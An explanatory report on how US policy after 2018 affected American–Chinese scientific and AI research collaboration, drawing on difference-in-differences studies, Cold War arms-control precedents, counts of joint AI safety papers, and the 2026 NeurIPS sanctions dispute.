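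Student records are therefore a better guide, although they don't single out AI. Flynn and colleagues estimate that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes as tensions rose. The number of Chinese graduate students has also fallen by 17% since 2019/20. Both declines are much smaller than 89%.

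## How much of the change did American policy cause?

American pressure on scientists with ties to China probably caused some of the decline in contact. After 2018, scientists who had worked with colleagues in the other country lost citations, grants and new partners, compared with similar scientists who had not. Most of the average losses were between 2% and 18%. The China Initiative's share of this is much harder to determine, because the initiative overlapped with the NIH investigations, visa restrictions, a trade war and a wider hostility towards China that began earlier. None of the four main studies measures the effect on AI.

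### How the studies separate policy from other trends

All four studies use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a similar unexposed group. The comparison is necessary because so much else changed around 2018 that counting joint papers before and after that year can't isolate the effect of policy.

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed life scientists in the United States, the group that depends most on NIH money. The exposed scientists had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group had co-authors abroad, but none in China. The table shows how many citations a scientist's papers from a single year had received, on average.

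| Group | Papers from 2015–18 | Papers from 2019–21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 383.8 | 147.4 | −62% |
| Comparison | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58% |

Citations fell steeply in both groups, mainly because newer papers have had less time to collect them. The exposed scientists' average fell 62%, to 147 citations. If they had followed the comparison group's trend, they would have averaged about 161. Their actual average was about 9% below that, and only this 9% gap could be the effect of the investigations.

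The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate if NIH had never sent its letters. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. The check matters here because the exposed scientists were far more successful to begin with. After adjusting for each scientist's earlier output and for whether the scientist was Asian, Jia and colleagues found that the groups had followed similar trends until 2018 and diverged in 2019.

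The other studies examined different groups. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the 2023 draft *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, looked at researchers in China. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered American scientists in all technical fields and added data on their grants. Flynn and colleagues defined exposure by ethnicity, inferred from names, rather than by past collaboration.

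| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with Chinese co-authors | 78,086 with co-authors in other countries only | 2015–2021 |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | 2013–2021 |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 with co-authors in other countries only | 2014–2023 |
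| Flynn and colleagues, students | Ethnically Chinese doctoral students | Other doctoral students | 2008–2019 |
| Flynn and colleagues, scientists | 45,177 ethnically Chinese scientists in the US | 228,139 other scientists in the US | 2013–2019 |

### What scientists with partners abroad lost

The best evidence that collaboration itself suffered comes from a study of researchers in China by Aghion and colleagues. Researchers who had relied on American co-authors wrote 7 to 8% fewer papers with Americans after 2018, relative to the change in papers with Europeans among those who had relied on European co-authors. Citations to the papers with Americans fell by about 14%, as did the number in top journals. The study weighted each paper by the share of its authors who were American, so these figures are not simple counts of joint papers.

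Most of the loss seems to have been in new relationships. In a typical year before 2018, about 24% of the exposed researchers published with an American for the first time. That figure fell by roughly two percentage points. The chance of publishing with an American partner of more than five years rose slightly, although the two groups were already diverging on this measure before 2018.

The researchers in China found replacement co-authors, but these had somewhat weaker publication records. The exposed group's total number of papers barely changed, but its papers in top journals fell by 9% and its citations by 6%. The 9% figure is more reliable because citations to the two groups had followed different trends before 2018. The most-cited third of researchers lost about 13% of their citations, twice the proportion the others lost.

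Aghion and colleagues also estimate that China as a whole lost about 20% of its top-journal papers. This estimate is much less secure because they attribute the entire fall in the American share of this work since 2017 to US policy, and assume that each lost collaboration led to as many lost papers for other Chinese researchers as for the exposed group. The losses they measured within that group amount to only about 1% of China's top-journal papers.

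On the American side, Jia and colleagues found that exposed scientists published about 2% fewer biomedical papers, and that these papers received about 10% fewer citations. Citations could have fallen because the work got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it, and the researchers could not tell which. The exposed scientists did not make up for lost Chinese collaborations by working more with scientists in other countries.

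Few of these people were investigated. NIH's 273 cases equal less than 1% of the number of scientists in the exposed group. Even if all the scientists in those cases had stopped publishing, that alone would probably not have lowered the group's average citations by 10%. The losses were also no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than at others. This suggests a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation or suspicion.

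Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how this worked. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had all but closed their laboratory. Others could legally have kept working with China but thought a reporting mistake could put their federal grants at risk. They also had to keep asking university administrators about changing rules. Several stopped taking on new projects with Chinese partners and so lost access to equipment, data-gathering laboratories and good students. Two said their best research had been with colleagues in China.

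Federal funding fell more than output did. Li and colleagues found that, after 2018, American scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal money per year than the comparison group. Funding from all sources fell by about 11%, a result of borderline statistical significance. The scientists may have applied less often or had more applications rejected. The study has no data on applications, but many grant holders in Xie and colleagues' survey had considered avoiding federal money, which makes the first explanation plausible.

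The exposed scientists also changed topics more often. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in each new paper with those cited in the scientist's earlier work. They give the example of Gang Chen, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists who changed topics lost less funding on average, but this did not hold for Asian scientists, those early in their careers or those in the fields with the most departures. Moving into a new field also puts scientists at a disadvantage, because their new peers don't yet know their work.

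Some left research altogether. By the end of 2021, 92% of the exposed scientists were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group. Asian scientists made up 56% of the exposed group but 64% of those who stopped publishing.

Matching scientists partly on their funding and output just before 2019 weakens this study. Aghion and colleagues explain why in their criticism of a similar study. Suppose exposed scientists publish one paper every year, while comparison scientists publish one every other year. If researchers select comparison scientists who happened to publish every year before the policy, most of them will later return to their usual rate, and the exposed group will appear to have benefited from the policy. This problem would hide part of the harm if scientists with Chinese partners were generally the more successful group, as they were in the life sciences.

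### Changes that began in 2016

The three studies of past collaborators all look for a change around 2018. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students and scientists began to behave differently about two years earlier, so it is difficult to attribute all of the change to the China Initiative.

From 2016 to 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. The drop was larger among graduates of top universities, who had the widest choice of where to go. Many seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries instead. Those who did study in the United States became 4% less likely to take their first job there.

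Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States published about 8% fewer papers than similar colleagues, and 11% fewer in American journals. They were also 10% more likely to stop publishing, which meant about 1,860 additional departures from research by the study's estimate.

The gap in doctoral enrolment grew by about five percentage points between 2015 and 2018. But students who started in autumn 2018 had normally accepted their places by that spring, before the State Department shortened some visas in June and months before Sessions announced the China Initiative. Of the students who enrolled from 2016 to 2019, only the 2019 group could have taken either measure into account. Refusal rates for Chinese student visas also had not jumped in 2016.

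The effects also reached people the policies did not target. Enrolment fell among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China, though less than among those who had. Output fell by about the same amount among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States whether or not they had professional ties to China. It fell by 5 to 6% even among those with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in America.

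Students' choice of where to study is perhaps the strongest evidence for a wider cause. Enrolment of ethnically Chinese doctoral students fell in Republican-leaning states but not measurably in Democratic-leaning ones, although federal visa rules and prosecutions applied in both. At one university in a Republican-leaning state, applications from Chinese citizens fell by about a third relative to those from other applicants, while a university in a Democratic-leaning state had no such fall. Only these two universities supplied suitable data, so the evidence from applications is much weaker than the evidence from enrolment.

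Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility drove people away before the government did much to exclude them. They point to Trump's 2016 campaign and to worsening American attitudes towards China. They also find that American research teams with ethnically Chinese members cited less work from China, though American teams as a whole did not. Scientists who fear suspicion might well avoid citing Chinese research, and it is hard to think of a purely scientific reason for the difference.

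But 2016 is rather early even for this explanation. Most students who enrolled that autumn had applied the previous winter, before Trump had won the Republican nomination, and papers published in 2016 usually report research that began earlier. Some of the change may therefore have a cause that the study does not identify. Part of the fall in ethnically Chinese professors' output may also have resulted from the fall in enrolment, which left them with fewer Chinese graduate students to work with.

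The finding about scientists with no ties to China is also less certain than it looks. Among the life scientists without Chinese co-authors in Jia and colleagues' data, Asian scientists' citations rose by about 9% after 2018 relative to those of their non-Asian colleagues. One would not expect this if suspicion had harmed every scientist with an Asian name. It does not contradict Flynn and colleagues outright, though, because "Asian" includes people of Indian, Korean and Japanese descent, and the baseline period includes some years after 2016.

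Policy may still have had a separate effect after 2018, even though the change began earlier. Jia and colleagues allowed for different trends among Asian and non-Asian scientists, so the 10% loss they found comes on top of anything that happened to Asian scientists in general. Non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors lost about as many citations as Asian ones. A general dislike of China is a poor explanation for a sudden fall in 2019 among American scientists who differed from their colleagues mainly in having co-authors in China, though it can explain why a student chose Canada over the United States.

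Most likely, a hostile climate began discouraging students and some ethnically Chinese scientists around 2016, and government action from 2018 caused a further loss among people with Chinese partners. It is probably impossible to separate the effect of the China Initiative from that of other government action with these data, because NIH sent its open letter to universities in August 2018, less than three months before Sessions' announcement, and Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" to mean all the restrictions on collaboration that year.

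Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Among scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. Of these, 61% said they wanted to distance themselves from partners in China because of the China Initiative, the most common reason given. That would be about one in ten scientists with recent Chinese projects. Some may have meant the whole crackdown rather than the programme itself, but this is the most direct evidence that the programme ended collaborations involving people who were never charged under it.

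### Rival explanations

**The pandemic** is the most obvious alternative explanation, since it disrupted travel and laboratories soon after the policies began. But it cannot explain the results of Flynn and colleagues, whose data end in 2019, or the start of the decline among life scientists. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Jia and colleagues, reported that the effect was already statistically significant in 2019 alone. Leaving out papers about COVID did not change the result.

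The pandemic may still have made the later losses larger. Everyone in both groups of life scientists had foreign partners, but China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, longer than most countries. An American with a partner in Wuhan therefore faced more disruption than one with a partner in Munich. The pandemic is less likely to have distorted the comparison among researchers in China, since both groups lived under the same restrictions.

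The student data don't fit well with the idea that better posts in China drew people home without any pressure from Washington, because ethnically Chinese students did not become more likely to enrol at Chinese universities after 2016. A general shortage of American jobs is not a good explanation either, because Indian graduates' stay rates in the United States were stable or rising.

For established scientists, it is harder to rule out the attraction of jobs in China as a cause, because those with Chinese co-authors were also the most likely to receive a Chinese job offer. Jia and colleagues found some evidence that exposed scientists were more likely to leave the United States, but so few moved that it hardly affected the results on output. In Li and colleagues' study, someone who moved to Beijing and kept publishing should not count as having left research.

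Between 2017 and 2021, American co-authors' share of Chinese publications fell from 3.5% to 2.4%, while the European share stayed at 2.4%. China's own scientific growth could also have made American partners less necessary, but that alone should have made European partners less necessary too. American partnerships were more common to begin with, so the two shares might have converged somewhat anyway, but a fall in the American share alone is difficult to explain without politics.

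In March 2020 the Chinese government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. This could have reduced joint papers with Americans from 2020 onwards. Simple counts of joint papers have no comparison group, so they can't separate this effect from that of American policy. The Chinese change matters less for Aghion and colleagues, because it applied to both of their groups. It could have added to the American life scientists' losses after 2019, because only the exposed group had partners in China.

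Two other Chinese measures came too late to explain most of these findings. The Data Security Law, which restricts the transfer of important data abroad, took effect in September 2021. Such a law can stop a joint project even when both researchers want to continue, but it could have affected only the last few months of the data on citations and co-authors. It is also unlikely to have led American agencies to give scientists less money. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. If so, the Chinese government has also become a cause of the separation in AI, but not of anything these four studies measured.

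### How large was the effect in AI?

The result closest to AI comes from Li and colleagues, who found that departures from research were concentrated in engineering and computing and in mathematics and the physical sciences, but AI is a small part of these categories. Jia and colleagues studied only the life sciences, and Flynn and colleagues combined 11 technical fields. Aghion and colleagues included computer science but found the largest losses in fields such as materials science, energy and pharmacology. Their measure of top-journal papers also suits AI poorly because it leaves out conference papers.

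American policy may have had a larger effect in AI than in most fields, because the US government treats AI as a sensitive technology and American and Chinese researchers wrote many AI papers together. Within the life sciences, losses were greater in fields with more US–Chinese collaboration. But nearly half of the leading Chinese AI researchers who stayed in the United States worked for companies in 2025. They needed federal grants less and so had less to fear from a mistake on a disclosure form.

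The results on students are also mixed. Enrolment fell most among graduates of top universities, who supply many of the best AI doctoral students. But the fall was concentrated in Republican-leaning states, and Stanford, Berkeley and MIT are all in Democratic-leaning ones. If computer science lost the same 15% as other fields, it would have lost roughly 120 Chinese doctoral students a year, based on CSET's estimate that about 3,400 were enrolled in 2018.

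If AI researchers reacted like the exposed researchers in China, a 7% loss would mean about 800 fewer joint AI papers in 2021, when the AI Index counted some 10,470. That is substantial, but it equals only about half a year's normal growth, because joint AI papers had increased by an average of 13% a year since 2010.

Such a loss, spread over 2019 to 2021, would lower annual growth by two or three percentage points. Growth in 2021 was about 2%, 11 points below the average. Aghion and colleagues note that the overall decline in US–Chinese collaboration was about twice as large as in their exposed group, whose members had more long-standing partners to fall back on. Even if policy caused all of that larger decline, it would explain less than half of the slowdown in joint AI papers.

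Policy since 2018 explains even less of the longer separation that Gallo and colleagues traced back to 2000. That separation would probably have continued without the China Initiative, though perhaps more slowly.

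## Why would joint research carry discussion of AI risk?

Joint research could help American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of AI, because people who work together learn to trust each other and use the same terms. But only a tiny share of joint AI papers concerned safety. And the Cold War scientists who influenced arms control met mainly to talk about weapons, not to write ordinary papers.

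The argument is that two researchers who write a paper together must agree on definitions, on which experiments would settle a question and on how to read the results. They also learn whether the other is honest and careful. If they later discussed a danger, such as AI systems that escape human control, they could tell whether they meant the same thing by it and what would count as evidence. Each would then advise officials at home, who would be more likely to believe their own expert than a rival government. If officials in both capitals understood the danger similarly, they could negotiate about it more easily.

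Any of these steps can fail. Co-authors may never talk about risk, experts may agree but have no access to officials, and officials may listen but still prefer to compete.

### Experts who share a cause

The political scientist Peter Haas developed the best-known theory of how experts shape agreements between countries. *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim.

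By this definition, co-authors are not automatically an epistemic community. Two people who write a paper on image recognition probably share standards of evidence. To form an epistemic community on AI risk, they would also have to agree on what makes AI dangerous and want governments to do something about it.

Haas argues that governments turn to such experts when they face a technical problem they don't understand, especially if the outcome depends on what other countries do. The experts can tell leaders where the national interest lies, or explain the problem so that leaders can work it out themselves. If members of the community get jobs in government and international organisations, their influence can last.

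AI fits these conditions fairly well, but Haas also accepts that power limits what experts can achieve. He cites a study of economic planning after the Second World War, which found that experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political fights. By 2018 AI was close to the centre of the rivalry between the United States and China.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the theory to nuclear weapons. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might start, which a group of American strategists and scientists supplied. They thought neither superpower would attack as long as the other could still strike back, but missile defences could upset this balance. A country might strike first if it expected its defences to stop whatever missiles its rival had left, and the rival would build more missiles to make sure some got through.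 Both countries could therefore be safer if they limited their defences.

Adler argues that the US government adopted this idea as a basis for negotiation, and that the idea spread to the Soviet Union and became the core of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The experts belonged to several factions with common opponents, so they did not need to agree on everything.

Adler's case only partly supports the argument for joint research, because the experts who developed the theory were American. Contact with Soviet scientists mattered later, when the Americans had to persuade the other side.

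### Pugwash and the missile treaty

Much of that persuasion happened at the Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists first met in July 1957. Pugwash became the model for Track II dialogues, which are regular policy talks between experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments.

Soviet participants did not accept the American theory at first. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who used Soviet archives in Moscow, describes how the Americans worked hard to convince them that missile defences should be limited or banned. Some of the Soviet scientists then made the same argument to their own government.

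Supporters credit Pugwash with much more. The *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, a summary of historians' work, says that people closely involved in negotiating the ABM Treaty and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests directly credited the conferences. It also reports that Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* adds the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the list.

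Historians are more cautious about Pugwash's influence. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that many relevant documents are still classified, that informal talks leave few records and that people close to Pugwash wrote several of the existing accounts. They are more confident that the conferences influenced the climate of opinion than that they changed policy directly. Politicians who later praised Pugwash may also have overstated its role.

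In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani considers what would have happened without the conferences and concludes that they probably contributed significantly to the treaty. But Rani finds only weak evidence that Soviet scientists changed their government's position. Soviet leaders had other reasons to favour limits, and Rani thinks they would have been about as likely to agree whether or not the scientists had convinced them that missile defences were dangerous. The case was also an obvious one to study because it seemed successful, so it is weak evidence of how often such talks work.

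Governments also interfered. China controlled its Pugwash delegation to serve state interests, although participants were supposed to speak as individuals. In the early 1960s the US State Department barred members of an official arms control advisory board from separately contacting Soviet scientists through Pugwash. American critics called the conferences a Communist front.

States can also sign treaties without trusting each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states often use arms control negotiations to gain an advantage over each other. Even if scientists helped bring about the ABM Treaty, their governments may have signed it for reasons that had little to do with a shared understanding of danger.

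### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The best Cold War precedent for joint research is a project to detect nuclear tests. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who all took part in the contacts between American and Soviet scientists in the 1980s, describe it in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*.

The 1963 treaty had left underground tests legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. American opponents of a complete ban claimed that the Soviet Union could weaken the seismic signal of a test by a factor of 300 by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. Soviet officials feared that foreign inspectors would spy.

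Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but Ronald Reagan was not interested. The following May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the academy, got government approval over a weekend.

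American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations with their Soviet colleagues. They chose instruments that could record high-frequency signals, which help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The two teams later set off chemical explosions to measure how well the rock under the test sites carried seismic waves. Soviet seismologists were able to come to Nevada two years after the first stations opened.

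In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American nuclear tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, a congressional staff member who worked on the measure, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the vote surprised even supporters of a test ban. He mentions that both Gorbachev's moratorium and Cochran's agreement had come about in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much the stations alone contributed.

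The Senate took another six years to agree, and by then the Soviet Union had dissolved. Congress then forced a halt to American testing and required the government to negotiate a full ban. Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has never entered into force, but von Hippel and colleagues say that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. American officials have accused Russia and China of conducting small secret tests.

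This project did two things that talks alone could not. It produced joint measurements on a question that had blocked an agreement for decades, and it showed that the Soviet government would let foreign scientists work near a nuclear test site.

But von Hippel and colleagues trace the scientists' contacts to exchanges about missile defence and nuclear arms, which began several years before the stations, rather than to ordinary research. Velikhov was also unusually well connected, since he had become a close adviser to Gorbachev. *The paradox of state strength*, another study by Evangelista, found that campaigners for disarmament had considerable success in changing Soviet security policy in the 1980s, but became less effective after 1989, although they were freer to speak. So in a centralised state, access to one leader may matter more than having many colleagues abroad.

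### How many joint papers were about safety?

AI safety was a very small field in both countries in 2018–2022. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Around 30% had an author at an American organisation and 12% had one at a Chinese organisation. The count leaves out work published only in Chinese, so it probably understates China's share.

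Even the 2% includes much research that has little to do with catastrophe. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that the Georgetown researchers behind these data defined safety broadly, going beyond threats to human survival, so a paper on biased predictions could count.

These figures allow only a rough estimate of the number of joint safety papers. If joint AI papers concerned safety as often as other AI papers did, about 210 of the 10,470 that the AI Index counted in 2021 were safety papers. Alternatively, China's 12% of safety papers is about 900 a year. Between 5% and 21% of Chinese AI papers had an American co-author, depending on the database, and the same proportions of those 900 would be between 45 and 190 joint safety papers a year. The two methods suggest a few hundred to about 1,000 joint safety papers from 2018 to 2022.

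The true figure could be higher if Chinese safety researchers were especially likely to work with Americans, who dominated the field. China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American safety researchers in 2017 and still was in 2022. But even twice that figure would be a tiny share of joint AI research.

American policy can therefore have prevented only a few safety papers. If AI research lost about 800 joint papers in 2021, as the results for researchers in China would imply, only about 16 would have concerned safety.

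The loss could be larger in future, because American researchers now have many more potential partners in China than when the China Initiative began. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page shows that the annual number of safety papers with a Chinese address grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 66% for those with an American address.

### Does ordinary research help?

Most joint papers were ordinary technical work. In AI research worldwide, 32% of papers from 2017 to 2022 were about computer vision, 15% about robotics and 11% about language, according to OODA Loop. Supporters of contact can reply that the subject hardly matters, because a researcher who comes to trust a colleague over years of work on image recognition can later call that colleague about AI risk.

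Joint research could plausibly lead to discussion of AI risk, but the nuclear cases do not show this happening. The scientists at Pugwash and in Kazakhstan had already decided that nuclear weapons were a danger and wanted their governments to act. No one knows how often researchers who write ordinary AI papers together go on to discuss risk. Their joint work may be more useful for helping the organisers of a dialogue find people who speak both languages and know both countries' laboratories.

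Critics can also object that researchers don't need a co-author to learn about AI safety, since most academic research is free to read. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This change came after joint papers had probably become a smaller share of AI research, so concern about risk can evidently grow without closer collaboration.

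Reading each other's papers isn't always enough, though. An American researcher can't learn from a published paper whether a Chinese colleague takes a danger seriously, or whether the two use a term such as "loss of control" in the same way. Researchers may also miss papers from the other country. The seismologists made their measurements together because neither government would have trusted the other's figures.

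The weakest step may be the last one, from experts to governments. Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), argues that joint research on governing AI can prepare the two countries for later agreements by giving them a common vocabulary. But Li concedes that this work rarely reaches policymakers. In Washington, the researchers who talk to Chinese experts mostly work in different professional circles from the analysts who brief Congress. Experts from the two countries have written a joint glossary of AI terms, for example, but the US standards agency has no process for using it.

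Chinese experts are often closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes foreign colleagues wonder whether they are speaking for themselves. The Pugwash conferences had the same problem with Soviet and Chinese delegates. Those talks still had some use, because a scientist who reports to the government can also carry an argument back to it.

### What rivals could safely share

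Safety research can also help a rival. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, a standard way to make it safer, also makes it more useful. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues look for safety topics where cooperation carries the least risk. They ask whether working together would advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal national secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm.

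They consider four areas and judge the first two in the table easier to share than the others.

| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer has used | Inspectors learn about secret hardware; a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government shapes the rules to favour its own companies |
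| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more powerful AI, or tampers with it |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal weaknesses in their country's defences, or ways to get more out of a model |

Verification research most resembles the work in Kazakhstan. A method for confirming how much computing power went into a model doesn't improve the model, and each country has more reason to trust a method it helped to design. A partner might still hide a flaw in the method to cheat later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

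Protocols are easier still, because they mostly record what both sides already know. They therefore need little new research, and officials and standards bodies could do much of the work without joint papers.

Evaluations are harder because a good test can also show developers how to make a model more capable. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since used the same instruction to improve their products. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could stick to less sensitive tests, such as whether a model makes false or biased statements. Those tests would be safer to share, but they would reveal little about the catastrophic risks that make contact between rivals seem worthwhile.

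The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Few AI safety methods can be separated so easily from the systems they protect.

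These ratings are expert judgments of risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure how much each kind of cooperation would achieve, so sharing research on a safe topic may do little good. Their approach still gives officials a way to decide which projects to permit. The NSF's planned ban on work with listed Chinese institutions would cover every topic, including methods of checking that both countries were keeping an agreement on AI.

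## Which contacts on AI risk were lost, and which survived?

Organised talks between American and Chinese experts on AI risk expanded after 2018, and the longest-running series began during the China Initiative. But ordinary contact between researchers became harder. The two governments let their science agreement lapse and then renewed a narrower version, some American academics grew nervous about visiting China, and in 2026 Chinese scientific bodies boycotted NeurIPS because of a dispute over sanctions.

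### The science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as the first major agreement between the two governments and, for the Americans, part of a strategy against the Soviet Union. The agreement set common terms for joint research, including who would own the results. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the cooperation that followed with improving the seasonal flu vaccine and helping to prevent millions of birth defects.

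The governments usually renewed the agreement every five years. The first Trump administration signed a revised version in September 2018, shortly before Sessions announced the China Initiative. When it came up again in August 2023, the two sides extended it by only six months, and did so again in February 2024, the South China Morning Post reported. The second extension ran out in August 2024, and nothing replaced it for more than three months. On 13 December officials signed a five-year renewal in Beijing and backdated it to August, according to VOA.

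The new version covers much less than earlier ones, which encouraged cooperation between universities as well as government agencies. It applies only to work between governments, and American officials said that it also excludes "critical or emerging technologies", which almost certainly include AI. At Washington's request, it states that neither country should arbitrarily detain visiting scientists or stop them from leaving, and it adds terms for exchanging data. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) notes that US agencies must now clear joint projects within their own government first. It calls the agreement a "narrow and weak bridge" but better than none.

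AI research probably lost little directly, since university researchers had never needed the agreement to write joint papers. US officials had always thought it covered only the government's own work. The Chinese government had taken it as support for scientific cooperation in general, so a Chinese university could have cited it when inviting an American, which is harder now.

The exclusion of sensitive technologies could matter more in future, because American and Chinese government laboratories would probably need a separate agreement to test AI models together for dangerous abilities. In April 2025, the press reported that the State Department planned to close the office that handles such agreements.

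### Visits and conversations

Contact between American and Chinese scientists fell sharply during the pandemic, and CSIS found that only some had resumed by 2025. Some Americans are still reluctant to visit China. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worried about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". Another computer science professor, at a leading public university, said he was very careful when dealing with Chinese colleagues even though his research is public. He also finds it very hard to get applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Chinese authorities have reportedly discouraged leading AI researchers from travelling to the United States.

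Ren added that he saw very few, if any, collaborations between the two countries. That may well be true of the people around him, but it can't be true of the whole field, since NeurIPS accepted 141 joint papers in 2025.

The two men's accounts are evidence of a chilling effect on ordinary academic contact. Neither man was talking about AI risk, so the accounts only indirectly support the idea that people stopped discussing it. An American who turns down an invitation to lecture in Beijing may also miss a useful conversation about dangerous AI over dinner. But missed conversations leave no record, and most would have been about something else, since so few AI researchers worked on safety.

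### The NeurIPS dispute

Conferences bring together people who have no joint project and may never have met. NeurIPS was one of the most important for American and Chinese AI researchers. According to an analysis cited by The Wire China, in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor.

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, the California charity that runs the conference, published its handbook for that year's authors and reviewers. The handbook said US law prohibited the foundation from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to anyone representing a sanctioned institution, so the conference would reject their papers. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Treasury Department's sanctions office for the names of these institutions.

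That link caused most of the trouble, because the tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. The strictest is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The US government freezes the assets of everyone on it and forbids Americans to do business with them, including by providing services. It uses the list mainly against terrorist groups and criminal organisations.

The tool also covers a list of companies that the US government links to China's military industry, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) explains that this list only bars Americans from trading the companies' shares. It does not apply to academic papers. But anyone who followed the link and found Huawei in the results would have concluded that the conference had banned Huawei's researchers.

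Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously excluded only institutions on the SDN list. The new wording also barred Huawei, a former conference sponsor, and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk from submitting papers. Their co-authors could not have submitted joint work either, so the rule could also have hurt American professors who worked with these companies.

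Accounts differ on what the tool covered. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) reports that it also included the Commerce Department's Entity List and that the rule would have affected Tencent. If so, the rule would have excluded some Chinese universities as well as companies, because several universities are on that list.

The China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March by calling on all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and stop submitting papers to it. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the federation said it would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the conference did not correct its mistake. The threat was serious because Chinese universities use that list when they decide on promotions.

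The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger body with ties to the government, joined in the next day. It accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). On 27 March it stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference and said it would spend the money on other conferences.

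The *Statement* (2026) from the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) also said that applicants for its projects could no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their main achievements. The rule covers only projects that CAST funds, and Chinese scientific societies may recognise the papers separately. Some commentators thought the rule would affect careers throughout Chinese science, which could happen if universities follow CAST's example.

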